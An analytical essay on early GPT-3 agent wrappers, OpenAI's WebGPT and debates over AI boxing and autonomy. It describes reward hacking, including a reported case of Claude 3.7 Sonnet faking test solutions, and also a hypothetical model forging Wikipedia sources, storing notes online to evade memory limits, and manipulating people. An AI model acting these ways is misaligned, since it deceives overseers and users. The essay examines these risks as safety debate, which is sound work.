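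In 2023 Branwen recalled that someone had connected the API to a command line in June 2020 and tried to make it autonomous. Only his recollection supports this, and he prefaced it with "I think". The claim is plausible because OpenAI's homepage showed a program that turned requests into commands, though such a program isn't autonomous if the user still decides whether to run them.

The shell aish, from April 2021, used the GPT-3 API to turn descriptions of tasks into commands. It asked for approval before running them, unless the user started it with a flag called "live-dangerously". The user could therefore change it from what Karnofsky called a tool into what he called an agent by typing one option. In a 2021 MetaFilter thread about aish, *~> how about a nice game of chess*, one user hoped that the flag would make the program uninstall itself.

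Other developers made different choices about approval. The GPT-3 program *gptcmd*, by atc0m, only generated the command. *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon* (Mandis, December 2022) described a toy that ran GPT-3's commands directly unless users turned on a "dry-run" mode, which showed a command without running it. Mandis warned that if someone asked the toy to delete all the important system files, it "100% would try".

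A programmer who wanted a loop, in which the model also receives the result of each command, had to keep GPT-3 from making up the results. GPT-3 continues a document with likely text, and the likely text after a command is the command's output, so GPT-3 tends to write the output itself. *You are GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes a way around this that Riley Goodside found in October 2022. Goodside's prompt had GPT-3 write commands for IPython, an interactive version of the programming language Python. IPython labels its results "Out[", so the software stopped GPT-3 whenever it began to write those characters. A person then did the wrapper's job by hand, pasting the command into IPython and the real result back into the prompt.

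### Shopping with a browser

In June 2021, Shameem (2021) gave GPT-3 access to the Chrome browser and the objective "please buy me Airpods". The model reached the product page on Walmart's website, then got sidetracked by the privacy policy.

Even a simplified web page was far too long for one prompt, so Shameem divided it into chunks. A separate call to the model proposed an action for each chunk, and further calls picked the best proposal in a knockout tournament. If the calls in each round run simultaneously, the time per action grows only with the logarithm of the page's length, which pleased Shameem, but the bill grows much faster. If a page has 16 chunks and the calls compare two proposals at a time, one click takes 16 calls for the proposals and 15 for the tournament. Doubling the page's length adds only one round but raises the total from 31 calls to 63.

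The model had no extra training for this, only examples in the prompt. Adept, a start-up, instead trained a Transformer to use software, much as OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-3 called WebGPT to search the web. Adept announced its model, ACT-1, on 14 September 2022. Through a Chrome extension, ACT-1 could observe a page and then click, type or scroll. In one demonstration, a single sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program that companies use to keep track of customers. Adept had sped up the videos and gave no success rates. It said that ACT-1 couldn't do everything, but that one piece of human feedback could correct a mistake.

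Two weeks later Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, showed natbot, a browser wrapper he had made in a couple of days. Friedman (2022) called it "quite flakey" and "just a toy", and credited Shameem's experiment and Adept's work as inspiration. At least two people replied that they had been building something similar. Another tried natbot on Walmart's site, which blocked it as a bot after about five seconds.

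Harrison Chase released the first version of LangChain, a Python package, on 24 October 2022. He had noticed at meetups that people experimenting with language models kept writing the same kinds of code, and he collected these patterns in the package. Chase (2025), in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, remembers it as a side project of perhaps 800 lines. He says its original tagline, about connecting language models to "external sources of computation and data", essentially described what people now call an agent.

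### How natbot worked

Friedman, in *natbot*, published the code for others to improve, and LangChain later copied it into its library. The cycle goes like this:

1. The wrapper takes a snapshot of the page's DOM, the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page. It throws out scripts, styling and everything outside the visible part of the window.
2. It sorts the remaining elements into links, buttons, input fields, images and plain text, and drops most of those that contain nothing to read or click.
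3. It gives each element a number and stores the position of its centre on the screen.
4. It puts the numbered list into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes one command.
5. If the command is to click on element 24, the wrapper looks up where element 24 is and clicks there.

According to Friedman, the hardest part was getting the page into a form that GPT-3 could read in a single prompt, and he hired a freelancer to help. Here are three of the 18 lines that describe Google's homepage in natbot's prompt:

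```
<link id=4>Images</link>
<input id=8 alt="Search"></input>
<button id=10>(Google Search)</button>
```

The prompt begins by telling GPT-3 that it is controlling a browser, and lists the commands it may give: scroll up or down, click on an element, type text into one, or type text and press Enter. Three worked examples follow. In the first, the objective is to find a two-bedroom house in Anchorage for under $750,000, and the right command on Google's homepage is `TYPESUBMIT 8 "anchorage redfin"`, which searches for a property website. The other two are about booking a table for four at a restaurant. The prompt ends with the current page, the user's objective, the web address and the previous command.

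Much of the strategy came from Friedman, who wrote in the prompt that the browser always starts on Google, that a search is the way to get to a useful page, and that the next command after a search should probably be a click. GPT-3 had to choose what to search for and which link to click.

GPT-3 had no commands for going back a page or opening a second tab. It also couldn't report that it had finished, so somebody had to notice that the table was booked and stop the program. The prompt included only its last command, so if it clicked on a useless link and then on another that led back to where it started, it might well click on the useless link again. *BrowseGPT*, a similar browser extension built on GPT-3, came with a warning that it would sometimes get stuck in a loop, click on the wrong thing or go to a page that didn't exist.

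LangChain's version also cuts off the page description after 4,500 characters. Since each scroll moves down a whole screen, something near the end of a crowded screen might never appear in the prompt.

A person chose the objective and could step in between the fourth and fifth steps. *nat/natbot* (Willison, 2022) described the original as a chat-style interface for driving the browser. In LangChain's version, the part that calls GPT-3 only returns the command, and separate code does the clicking and typing. A programmer could show each command to a user for approval, or connect the two parts to run each one automatically.

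### Plans that read well and plans that run

Demonstrations show that GPT-3 could do something at least once. The best evidence from this period of how often it succeeded is an experiment in a simulated house. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 the name of a household task, such as "make breakfast", and one example of a different task with its steps. GPT-3 then wrote a plan without any training on the simulator, VirtualHome, which accepts 42 kinds of action, such as walking and opening.

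They tested whether the plans were correct and executable on 88 tasks. Ten people read each plan and judged whether it would complete the task. A plan counted as executable if the simulator could parse every step and the steps were consistent with common sense. For example, a plan for taking milk from the fridge must include opening the fridge first.

| Who wrote the plan | Correct, according to readers | Executable | Average number of steps |
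|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.3% | 39.4% | 4.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 77.9% | 7.8% | 9.7 |
| GPT-3 with translated steps | 66.1% | 73.1% | 7.4 |
| People | 70.1% | 100% | 9.7 |

Readers slightly preferred GPT-3's plans to those written by people, but the comparison favored GPT-3 because the people had to use a rigid graphical editor while GPT-3 could produce any text. The simulator could carry out fewer than one in twelve of GPT-3's plans. Some steps used words the simulator couldn't interpret, such as "microwave the chocolate milk", and others combined several actions. The simulator could carry out a larger share of GPT-2's plans, but only because GPT-2 often repeated the example instead of addressing the task.

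The third row shows how much a wrapper can reduce this problem. Huang and colleagues listed all 47,522 steps the simulator allows. Whenever GPT-3 proposed a step, a second, smaller language model found the allowed steps closest to it in meaning, and the wrapper added the best match to the prompt before GPT-3 wrote the next one. The wrapper also chose an example that resembled the task. The share of executable plans rose from 7.8% to 73.1% without any change to GPT-3. Correcting each step before GPT-3 wrote the next one mattered a lot, as only 40.1% of plans were executable when the wrapper translated them after GPT-3 had finished.

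The improvement came with a fall of about 12 percentage points in the share of plans that readers judged correct. The translation handled compound steps badly, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, and sometimes ended a plan too early. Part of the fall occurred because the simulator lacked some of the actions that the tasks needed.

These results help explain why GPT-3 could seem so close to being an agent. A person who carries out a plan fills in whatever it leaves out. Someone who reads "get the milk," for example, opens the fridge without thinking about it. The 2016 argument treats the human mostly as a reviewer who adds delay and catches some errors. A firm that removes the person also needs another way to fill in what the plan leaves out.

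The test was harsh in one respect, however, because GPT-3 got no feedback from the simulator and so couldn't respond to a closed fridge by trying again. Natbot received the page that resulted from each click.

### How errors add up

Small error rates compound over a long task. If a wrapper gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, it completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. To complete that task nine times out of ten, it needs about 99.5% accuracy on each step.

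In the simulated house, 7.8% of the untranslated plans were executable, and they had an average of 9.7 steps, so by the same formula each step was right about 77% of the time. For the translated plans, it was about 96%. These figures are approximate, because the plans varied in length and the mistakes in a plan probably weren't independent. Still, the improvement per step was enough to make executable plans about nine times as common.

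An agent that can fix its own mistakes does much better. Suppose it gets 95% of its steps right at the first attempt, and detects and fixes four out of five of its mistakes. Then only 1% of steps end in failure, and it completes the 20-step task 82% of the time instead of 36%. Wrappers from this period were poor at fixing mistakes. greshake's *Alice* connected a terminal to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, and returned each command's results and error messages to the model. The user was supposed to be able to accept, skip or deny each command. Greshake found that the model very rarely produced a series of new plans when something failed, and that it wasn't very successful at tasks with many steps. It also generated fake terminal output and repeated claims that it had no access to a computer.

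The break-even rule, by which dropping the reviewer pays if the cost of review exceeds the cost of the extra errors, shows what this meant for a user. Suppose that ordering headphones takes 20 steps and $2 worth of somebody's time, and that a botched order costs $10 to sort out. A user who watches the wrapper catches 80% of its mistakes, but spends as long watching as they would have spent ordering. With these invented figures, the average cost of an order is:

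| | Wrapper gets 95% of steps right | Wrapper gets 99% of steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Order by hand | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Watch the wrapper and correct it | $3.82 | $2.39 |
| Leave the wrapper alone | $6.42 | $1.82 |

At 95% reliability, the user does best to order the headphones themselves. At 99%, letting the wrapper run unsupervised is slightly better than the alternatives. Watching it is never worthwhile, because that takes as long as doing the job. This partly supports Branwen, since a browser agent of this kind is useful only if nobody has to supervise it. But it also means there was little reason to use one until the model became much more reliable.

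Shell commands were different because a request such as finding all files larger than a gigabyte takes one command, so errors can't build up. Checking the command is often quicker than remembering how to write it, so GPT-3 could be useful as a tool. The "live-dangerously" flag would save an aish user perhaps a second or two per command, which isn't much in return for the risk of losing files.

### Attempts and customers

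People were eager to build agents out of GPT-3. Several did so independently, within days, and with no prospect of being paid. This confirms the easiest part of Branwen's prediction, that people would try.

There is much less evidence that anyone relied on the results. By July 2024 natbot had 1,881 stars and 281 copies on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *natbot*, but starring a program takes one click, and somebody may copy it just to see how it works. Adept's investors were betting on future customers. *A Human-Centric Path to AGI* (Motamedi, 2022) announced a first investment of $65 million in April 2022, before ACT-1 was public, and the company raised another $350 million the following March, according to Adept's *Announcing our Series B* (2023).

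In *LangChain's Second Birthday* (2024), Chase recalls that early users consistently said the unreliability of language models was a big obstacle. It was easy to get a prototype running, but it took serious effort to get the model to make the right decisions every time. By the summer of 2023, users were also complaining that LangChain's ready-made agents weren't reliable enough and gave them too little control. The company responded with another product, LangGraph, which lets developers decide how much autonomy to give an agent and put a human in the loop.

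Besides unreliability, OpenAI's approval process may have kept wrappers from becoming more than demonstrations. In 2020, OpenAI approved applications one by one, and its reviewers asked how open-ended and how risky each one was. A browser agent that accepts any objective would have been hard to approve on both grounds. If few companies had permission to sell such a product, the lack of customers is weaker evidence of low demand. But the approval process doesn't explain why the people who built the wrappers called them toys.

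AutoGPT repeated the pattern in 2023 with newer OpenAI models and became famous very quickly. It was an autonomous loop that worked through a list of goals by searching the web, reading pages and starting further copies of the model. In an example from Weights & Biases, a machine learning software company, the goals are to look up the weather in Dublin and San Francisco, calculate the difference and shut down. A person could have made the comparison in about a minute. The prompt includes a warning that the model's short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words, and the constraint "No user assistance".

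Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, thought that LangChain and AutoGPT had caught on before they worked in practice. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he compared them with chain of thought, the technique of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered this technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release, but it didn't spread widely at first because few people had access to the model and the technique didn't yet work very well. Chain of thought later became standard, which suggests that an idea's early failure to catch on is weak evidence against it.

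### Whether wrapped models are easier to oversee

A developer who wants a more capable system can train a larger model or build a better agent wrapper around a weaker one. Christiano thought the wrapper was safer. Much of the worry about turning tools into agents instead compares agents with tools, and assumes that agents are more dangerous.

Christiano's main reason was that people can follow what a wrapped model is doing. The wrapper breaks a job into parts that people understand, and the parts communicate in readable language. With natbot, for instance, anyone can look at the list of page elements, the objective and the command, and see where it went wrong. The model also chooses each step by predicting what a person would do, so it should avoid steps that people would find unacceptable. This also means nobody has to reduce the goal to a number that the system could exploit. If wrappers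 do more of the work, a system can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, and he considered weaker models less likely to deceive their developers.

He also argued that neglecting wrappers could be risky. If companies spent billions on larger models and very little on agents, a small investment in agents later might suddenly make those models much more capable. Working on agents now would leave fewer easy gains for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it down by about half a day later, when time would be more valuable. He was still hesitant about speeding up agents on purpose.

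The comparison is sensible, but it holds ability fixed, which developers don't have to do. A company with a good wrapper can put its largest model inside and get a system more capable than either that model alone or a weaker model in the same wrapper. Readable steps also help only if somebody reads them. In the headphones example, the agent becomes worth using once the user stops watching, though a company could still inspect a sample of the logs afterwards or have software check them.

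Christiano's argument relies on a model that imitates what people would do, so it fits GPT-3's wrappers better than it fits many later agents. He excluded systems that developers optimise from end to end, and wrote that language model agents might become as useful as people before they seriously cheated on their goals. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks, and in 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in this way by faking solutions to programming tests. Such an agent's commands are as readable as natbot's, but they are no longer just guesses about what a person would do.

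## The dispute over training GPT-3 to use the web

Most people who connected GPT-3 to a browser or a terminal used the model as OpenAI supplied it and put a few examples in the prompt. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) described versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI itself had trained to search the live web, read pages and write answers with references. Some people on the forum LessWrong considered this a dangerous direction for AI research, though they agreed that WebGPT itself was harmless.

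### How WebGPT browsed

WebGPT's browser consisted entirely of text. At each step, the wrapper gave the model a summary that included the question and the part of the current page it had scrolled to. The model replied with one command. It could:

- search with Microsoft's search engine, Bing
- click on a link, or go back to the previous page
- scroll, or find a phrase on the page
- quote a passage
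- stop and write the answer, or stop because the question was nonsense or too controversial

The wrapper ignored anything else the model wrote. Each step began with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only record of earlier steps. When the model quoted a passage, the wrapper saved the text with the page's title and domain. Browsing continued until the model ended it, took 100 actions or collected the maximum amount of quoted text. The model then received the question and its quotations, and wrote an answer. For example, it drew on pages from Vermont Public Radio, the University of Virginia and the language-learning company Babbel to explain why people consider certain words "bad".

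WebGPT was an agent while it was browsing, although one with very limited powers. Its users received only an answer, as they would from a tool, but it could take a hundred actions in a row without approval, which is more than the few safe look-ups Karnofsky had allowed a tool to make by itself.

### How OpenAI trained it

Nakano and colleagues believed that a model trained only on ordinary text could not use their browser, because it wouldn't know the commands. That was probably too pessimistic, since Shameem's shopping experiment six months earlier had needed only examples in the prompt. But they also wanted good answers, and for that they used four methods:

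1. Imitation learning. People answered questions with the same browser, and the model learned to predict their commands from about 6,000 of these demonstrations. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.
2. A reward model. People compared pairs of answers that the models had written to the same question, about 21,500 pairs in all. A second network learned from most of these comparisons to give any answer, with its references, a score.
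3. Reinforcement learning. The browsing model practised on new questions, and the reward model's score for the final answer was its reward. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the imitation model, because a model that trains against a score for long enough tends to find answers that score well without being good.
4. Best-of-n selection. The system answered the same question n times, and the reward model picked the answer with the highest score. This needs no further training, but it multiplies the cost of each answer.

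The scores work like chess ratings. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))
```

A lead of one point therefore means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time.

### How much browsing helped

The best system used the largest version of GPT-3 and chose from 64 attempts. Here a tie counts as half a win for each side:

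| Comparison | Share of wins for the former |
|---|---|
| Best of 64 attempts, against the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best of 64 attempts, against the top-voted answer on Reddit | 69% |
| Best of 64 attempts, against one attempt by the imitation model | 68% |
| One attempt after reinforcement learning, against one attempt by the imitation model | 58% |

The 56% is impressive because the model had learned to browse by imitating these same people, and a perfect imitator would win only half the time. If the formula above holds across these comparisons, a single attempt by the imitation model would have beaten the demonstrators about 37% of the time, rising to about 45% after reinforcement learning. Selection did more than reinforcement learning to help the system outperform the demonstrators. Adding reinforcement learning to selection brought little benefit, so Nakano and colleagues left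 it out of their final models.

They suggest several reasons. A system with 64 attempts can visit many more websites and judge what it finds with hindsight. Reinforcement learning may also have been more likely to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

This is mixed evidence for the half of Branwen's argument that concerns intelligence. Ratings of the models' own answers helped the system outperform the people who taught it, which fits his view that imitation alone is not enough. But the model that did the browsing had learned to browse only by imitation, and another network then chose among its answers.

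It's harder to tell how much the browser contributed. The demonstrators had the same browser, so the 56% figure doesn't measure its value. The Reddit comparison isn't much better evidence, because people on that forum want an original, simple explanation, and many questions attract only a few low-effort answers.

The most useful comparison is with GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The best WebGPT model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. GPT-3's answer under one of the test's two prompts was seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT's was that you might cut yourself. All three WebGPT models did better than every GPT-3 model on both measures, though the smallest WebGPT model had only 760 million parameters, less than 1/200 of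 the number in the full GPT-3.

A WebGPT model that small probably owed much of its success to what it read. But it was also trained on demonstrations and picked the best of four attempts, and people graded its answers while software graded GPT-3's. Isolating the effect of browsing would require giving GPT-3 the same training and selection without the browser. Reading could also mislead WebGPT. When asked whether a wish made in a dream will come true, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

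A person could have approved every click without making WebGPT's answers worse, so the lack of approval did not improve them. But 64 attempts at a question, with up to 100 actions each, can require as many as 6,400 approvals. At five seconds per approval, that would take almost nine hours. The economic half of Branwen's argument therefore applies well to WebGPT, at least while its actions are too harmless to be worth checking.

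### The risk of a forged source

WebGPT had live access to the web both during and after training. Nakano and colleagues considered what could happen if such a model could also fill in forms. It could edit a Wikipedia article to support its answer and then quote the article as a reliable-looking source. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, the model might do it by accident. If the resulting answer got a high score, reinforcement learning would make the model more likely to do it again.

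WebGPT's developers thought the risk from its actions was very low, because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. They said that a sufficiently capable system might find a way around such limits, citing the novel *Crystal Society*, but that WebGPT was nowhere near that capable. Because much more capable models might pose much more serious risks, they argued that the burden of proof for giving a model access to the web should rise with its capabilities, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which are meant to catch exploitative behavior early.

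This was a reasonable judgement about a model that often failed to tell a good source from a bad one. But the WebGPT paper didn't say how capable a model would have to be before the standard changed, or what would count as proof. A company could therefore accept the principle and still connect every new model to the web.

Leaving out reinforcement learning doesn't entirely remove the problem either. Suppose WebGPT could edit Wikipedia, and one of its 64 attempts forged a source there. If that attempt scored highest, the user would receive its answer. Otherwise the system would discard the answer, but the false edit would remain on Wikipedia.

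A model that can only read the web also has a milder version of the same incentive. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their method rewards the model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even when those references don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions in a question.

### Whether OpenAI had let GPT-3 out of the box

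In a LessWrong thread that December, someone asked whether OpenAI had let GPT-3 "out of the box". A boxed AI can interact with the world only through a channel its developers control. One person answered that the only reason OpenAI hadn't let an AGI out was that it didn't have one yet. Another answer quoted OpenAI's description of the project, in which OpenAI acknowledged that following links can have side effects.

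Those side effects come from the way browsers send requests. A browser normally asks for a page with a GET request and submits a form with a POST request. WebGPT could follow links only with GET requests, which by the web's standards shouldn't change anything on the site, but one commenter pointed out that on many sites they do. Browsers used to open links in advance to save time, and they do so less now partly because links that people had never clicked on logged them out or deleted their files. So limiting WebGPT to a list of permitted commands doesn't cleanly separate reading from acting, although most such accidents need a visitor who is logged in, which WebGPT presumably was not.

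The same answer called DeepMind's competing work even more alarming "from a tool-AIs-want-to-be-agent-AIs perspective". Someone else concluded that organisations likely to build AGI don't box their systems, and that people who talk about boxing should admit it. Someone joked in reply that those people would then have to admit that tool AIs want to be agent AIs and that boxing had always been irrelevant, adding, "True AI boxing, comrade, has just never been tried!"

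The release does support part of Branwen's prediction. Within 18 months of announcing GPT-3's API, a leading company gave its model more freedom because that made the model more useful. But this doesn't show that boxing is irrelevant. OpenAI deliberately left out forms, which is a partial box, and its willingness to open a box for a weak model is limited evidence of what it would do with a dangerous one.

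### Habryka's objection

The argument resumed in August 2022 in the comments on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022), a post by Jacob Hilton, who had led the WebGPT project. Some readers were hostile. One compared the post to the tobacco company Philip Morris promising a smoke-free future, and another thought this comparison was overstated but still useful as satire.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to WebGPT in particular. He described it as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet", which he thought was about the worst direction AI could take in terms of immediate risks. He didn't think it was risky to connect a model of GPT-3's ability to the internet, but he worried that the project's main effect would be to encourage others to do the same with better models. He mentioned Adept as a company that seemed to be following a similar approach.

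Habryka's description fits some of the experiments better than the final models, which used no reinforcement learning. But he was mainly concerned about what a model would learn from using the internet. Training there rewards skilful action, and many actions have permanent effects, so people can't easily supervise the training or undo mistakes. A model with access might also learn to manipulate people. It could store information online for later copies of itself, which would defeat safety plans that depend on a model having no long-term memory.

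Habryka's case holds only if there is a period in which models can do serious harm with web access but not without it, and if WebGPT made other developers noticeably more likely to train models this way.

The evidence for the latter was thin. One commenter found that Facebook's AI researchers had published a language model that could use a search engine six months before WebGPT. That system was more limited, because it only wrote a query and received documents, whereas WebGPT could click on links and start new searches. Still, developers were already moving toward language models that use the web, as Shameem's experiment also shows.

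### Hilton's defence

Hilton said that WebGPT was meant to explore truthfulness and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. Raters struggle to check arbitrary factual claims, but can much more easily check whether a quotation supports a claim. People can also inspect everything WebGPT did to reach an answer.

Hilton had addressed the worry about letting AI out of the box in an earlier post, and considered it serious but weakly supported. Hilton argued that as models improve, they need less access to the outside world to cause harm, so restrictions would have to be very tight to make much difference, and this would make research much more expensive. In the short term, giving models some access could even help, because developers would discover the risks while little was at stake and learn to monitor their systems. Hilton did see a clear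 line at training models on tasks that require them to change something in the real world, and thought people should think hard before crossing it.

Habryka thought the argument about tight restrictions supported the opposite conclusion. He replied that if a capable model can do great harm with very little access, developers should restrict access a lot, even though that is inconvenient.

Both points make sense, but for different models. Taking away the browser helps a great deal if a model could do serious harm through it but not through a channel that only returns answers for people to read, and does little if the model can persuade its readers to act for it. Hilton accepted that there might be a middle period with models of the first kind, and that bad precedents could make it worse, but didn't find the argument persuasive. Habryka thought most practical plans for making AI safe were counting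 on this period. Others in the thread disagreed with him, and one couldn't think of anybody at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing.

The part of Hilton's defence about learning early depends on failures appearing while they are still minor, and on developers noticing them and changing what they do.

### Christiano's case for weaker models with more access

Paul Christiano went further than Hilton. Nakano and colleagues thank him and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, so he was not a neutral observer. Early on, when the team was wondering whether the risks were significant, he had told them that the case for going ahead was overwhelming.

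Christiano thinks the worst risks come from models that pursue goals in ways people don't understand, or that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Both dangers grow as models get smarter. A developer who cuts a model off from the web has to make up for the lost usefulness, probably with a smarter model. Christiano would rather have "dumber models doing more useful things". He later made a similar argument for agent wrappers.

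WebGPT's results on TruthfulQA are decent evidence that access to a browser can make up for a model's smaller size, since a very small model with a browser did better than the full GPT-3 without one.

Christiano also thought that a model smart enough to be dangerous with access to the internet would very likely be dangerous without it. A company that relied on a box would be in an unstable position, because a single leak could be catastrophic. He compared the problem to standing next to someone holding a knife, and argued that people should build an AI only if it wouldn't stab them when their backs were turned. He agreed that some extra precautions made sense, but browsing the web seemed to him a very minor power compared with those an AI would need to be useful.

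He expected that if a successor to WebGPT learned to cheat for reward, the example would reduce risk by teaching people about the problem, and would do almost no direct harm. His view would have been very different if WebGPT had accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities.

He was less sure about publicity. WebGPT was a cool thing to do with AI, he wrote, and might attract more people and money to the field. He could imagine this making its publication harmful on balance, but didn't think it did. Habryka thought WebGPT was among the work that had done most to bring dangerous AI closer, because it could make language models much more profitable. Christiano replied that nearly all of the acceleration came from products that earn money and attract investment, or directly from building larger models. But if web access is what makes a product worth paying for, WebGPT may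 have contributed to the acceleration through such products.

His argument holds only if intelligence is far more dangerous than web access and developers will use access as a substitute for intelligence. WebGPT is poor evidence that they will, because OpenAI also gave its largest model a browser and got its best results that way.

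## How much autonomy buyers want: Katja Grace's objection

Habryka feared that web access would make language models much more profitable, and Branwen's argument implies that further steps towards autonomy would too. Katja Grace, of the research organisation AI Impacts, thought buyers might choose systems with much less autonomy than they could get. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had made a related forecast in 2019.

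### Drexler's bounded services

A forum reference page, *AI Services (CAIS)*, defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A program that translates a document is a service because it stops once it has returned the translation. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) forecast that such services could eventually do everything people want from a very intelligent AI, leaving little practical reason to build a general agent with open-ended goals of its own.

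His reason was that people value AI for the particular things it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. None of these jobs needs every skill, so nobody has to put every skill into one system. People will keep wanting new services, but developing a service is itself a task that AI can gradually take over.

Drexler's forecast included agents as well as tools. A self-driving car, for example, is an agent whose job ends when the passenger arrives. He also didn't think weak demand would keep general agents from existing. So many people want to build artificial general intelligence that he expected someone to do it unless others actively prevented it.

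Drexler accepted the economic half of Branwen's argument for fast decisions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares, but not for long-term ones, where the stakes are higher, there is less hurry, and it's often unclear what would count as a good result. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. His example was American nuclear strategy, which people have revised over decades even though it includes very fast responses.

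Amdahl's law supports him. If managers take one week to approve a plan that takes 100 weeks to carry out, removing them speeds up the whole process by only 1%. If AI cuts the work to ten weeks, removing them speeds it up by 10%, and if AI cuts the work to one week, removing them speeds it up by 100%. So Drexler's distinction becomes less useful as AI speeds up the work.

Richard Ngo expected companies to replace even their top executives with AI for the sake of efficiency. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he imagined a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's advice or on how another AI carries it out. The company would then have no reason to keep the executive, and might merge its narrow AIs into a single system with an unbounded goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

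Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority unless somebody forced them out, because handing over ever higher decisions brings growing risks for shrinking benefits. The break-even rule for reviewers supports him if the executive catches any errors at all. If a review costs $50,000 and a bad decision costs $100 million, the review is worth paying for when it prevents a bad decision more than once in 2,000 cases. But Ngo's executive prevents none, and a reviewer who prevents no errors isn't worth paying for. How soon companies reach that point depends on how good the AI is and whether the executive contributes something besides catching errors. Drexler thought human oversight was valuable in itself, because it is how a system finds out what people want.

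Ngo also predicted that if many services needed similar abilities, combining them would be more efficient. GPT-3 supported this a year later, since one model could translate, answer trivia questions and write code. This is evidence against a future of separately trained specialists, but weaker evidence against bounded services. Drexler had pointed out that a translation system can benefit from knowing a lot about the world and still only translate.

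### Degrees of goal-directedness

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looked for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous for humanity. The argument starts from the claim that such systems will be goal-directed, partly because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. Grace objected that "goal-directed" can mean very different things, and that the kind of goal-directed behaviour people will pay for may not be dangerous.

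The clearest example of the dangerous kind is a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever it expects to produce the best result by some fixed measure. It has a reason to take control of anything that could help, which brings it into conflict even with others whose goals seem compatible with its own. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes would satisfy both, but the two may still compete for the energy to make them.

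Most goal-directed things are much less extreme than a true maximiser. A simple thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees, and a better one might also open and close the windows. A far more extreme system would upgrade the house, pay for research, influence the surrounding culture and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace calls anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser a pseudo-agent. Every real goal-directed system, including every human, is a pseudo-agent, because exact maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation.

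Grace was most interested in what she called weak pseudo-agents, which make an outcome much more likely but act less like maximisers than people do. They don't search for new ways to bring it about or alter themselves to pursue it more consistently. For example, a cleaning robot might consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without ever looking for ways to become a better cleaner.

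A weak pseudo-agent is still an agent under Karnofsky's distinction, because nobody approves its steps. Natbot was probably a weak pseudo-agent. It clicked on whatever a person with the same objective would likely click on, and it didn't look for strange new ways to get a restaurant table. So most of Grace's objection is about what GPT-3 agents would be like, and is compatible with the prediction that people would turn GPT-3 into agents.

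### The level a buyer would choose

Grace thought people would pay for goal-directedness because it saves them from working out a strategy. Without it, a system might do almost all the same thinking, but a person would have to decide what would achieve the objective and ask for that. This is largely compatible with Drexler's view that people will keep strategic decisions, because he and Grace mostly had different decisions in mind. A hotel owner might let a system decide which discounts will fill the rooms but still want to decide whether to sell the hotel.

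A weak pseudo-agent provides some of this benefit, though less than a maximiser would. But if maximisers tend to do great damage, milder versions of the same problem should bother their owners long before anything catastrophic happens. An owner who can't state exactly what they want will get results they didn't expect. Grace concluded that buyers probably favour a level of goal-directedness that gets them much of what they want without side effects bad enough to outweigh the benefit.

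Suppose the hotel owner can choose how much freedom to give the system. All the figures are invented, in thousands of dollars a year:

| What the system does | Benefit to owner | Side effects for owner | Harm to others | Owner's net gain | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests offers | 40 | 2 | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Makes the kinds of offer the owner has listed | 70 | 5 | 5 | 65 | 60 |
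| Finds new methods within some rules | 90 | 15 | 20 | 75 | 55 |
| Does whatever fills the rooms | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 | −60 |

The owner does best with a system that finds new methods within rules. A system that does whatever fills the rooms might post fake reviews of other hotels, and the owner would lose more from the resulting trouble than they gained from the extra guests. But society as a whole does best with a system that only makes the listed kinds of offer. Grace conceded that buyers will probably choose more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people, but she saw no reason to expect a very high degree of it.

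Her conclusion depends on who bears the harm. If developers reduce the owner's side effects in the last row from 60 to 20, perhaps by making the fake reviews harder to trace, the owner's net gain rises to 80. The owner will then choose that system even though others still lose 100. If the owner has to compensate everyone the system harms, they will prefer the listed offers. So Grace's argument works well for failures that annoy customers, but badly for those that customers don't notice or don't pay for.

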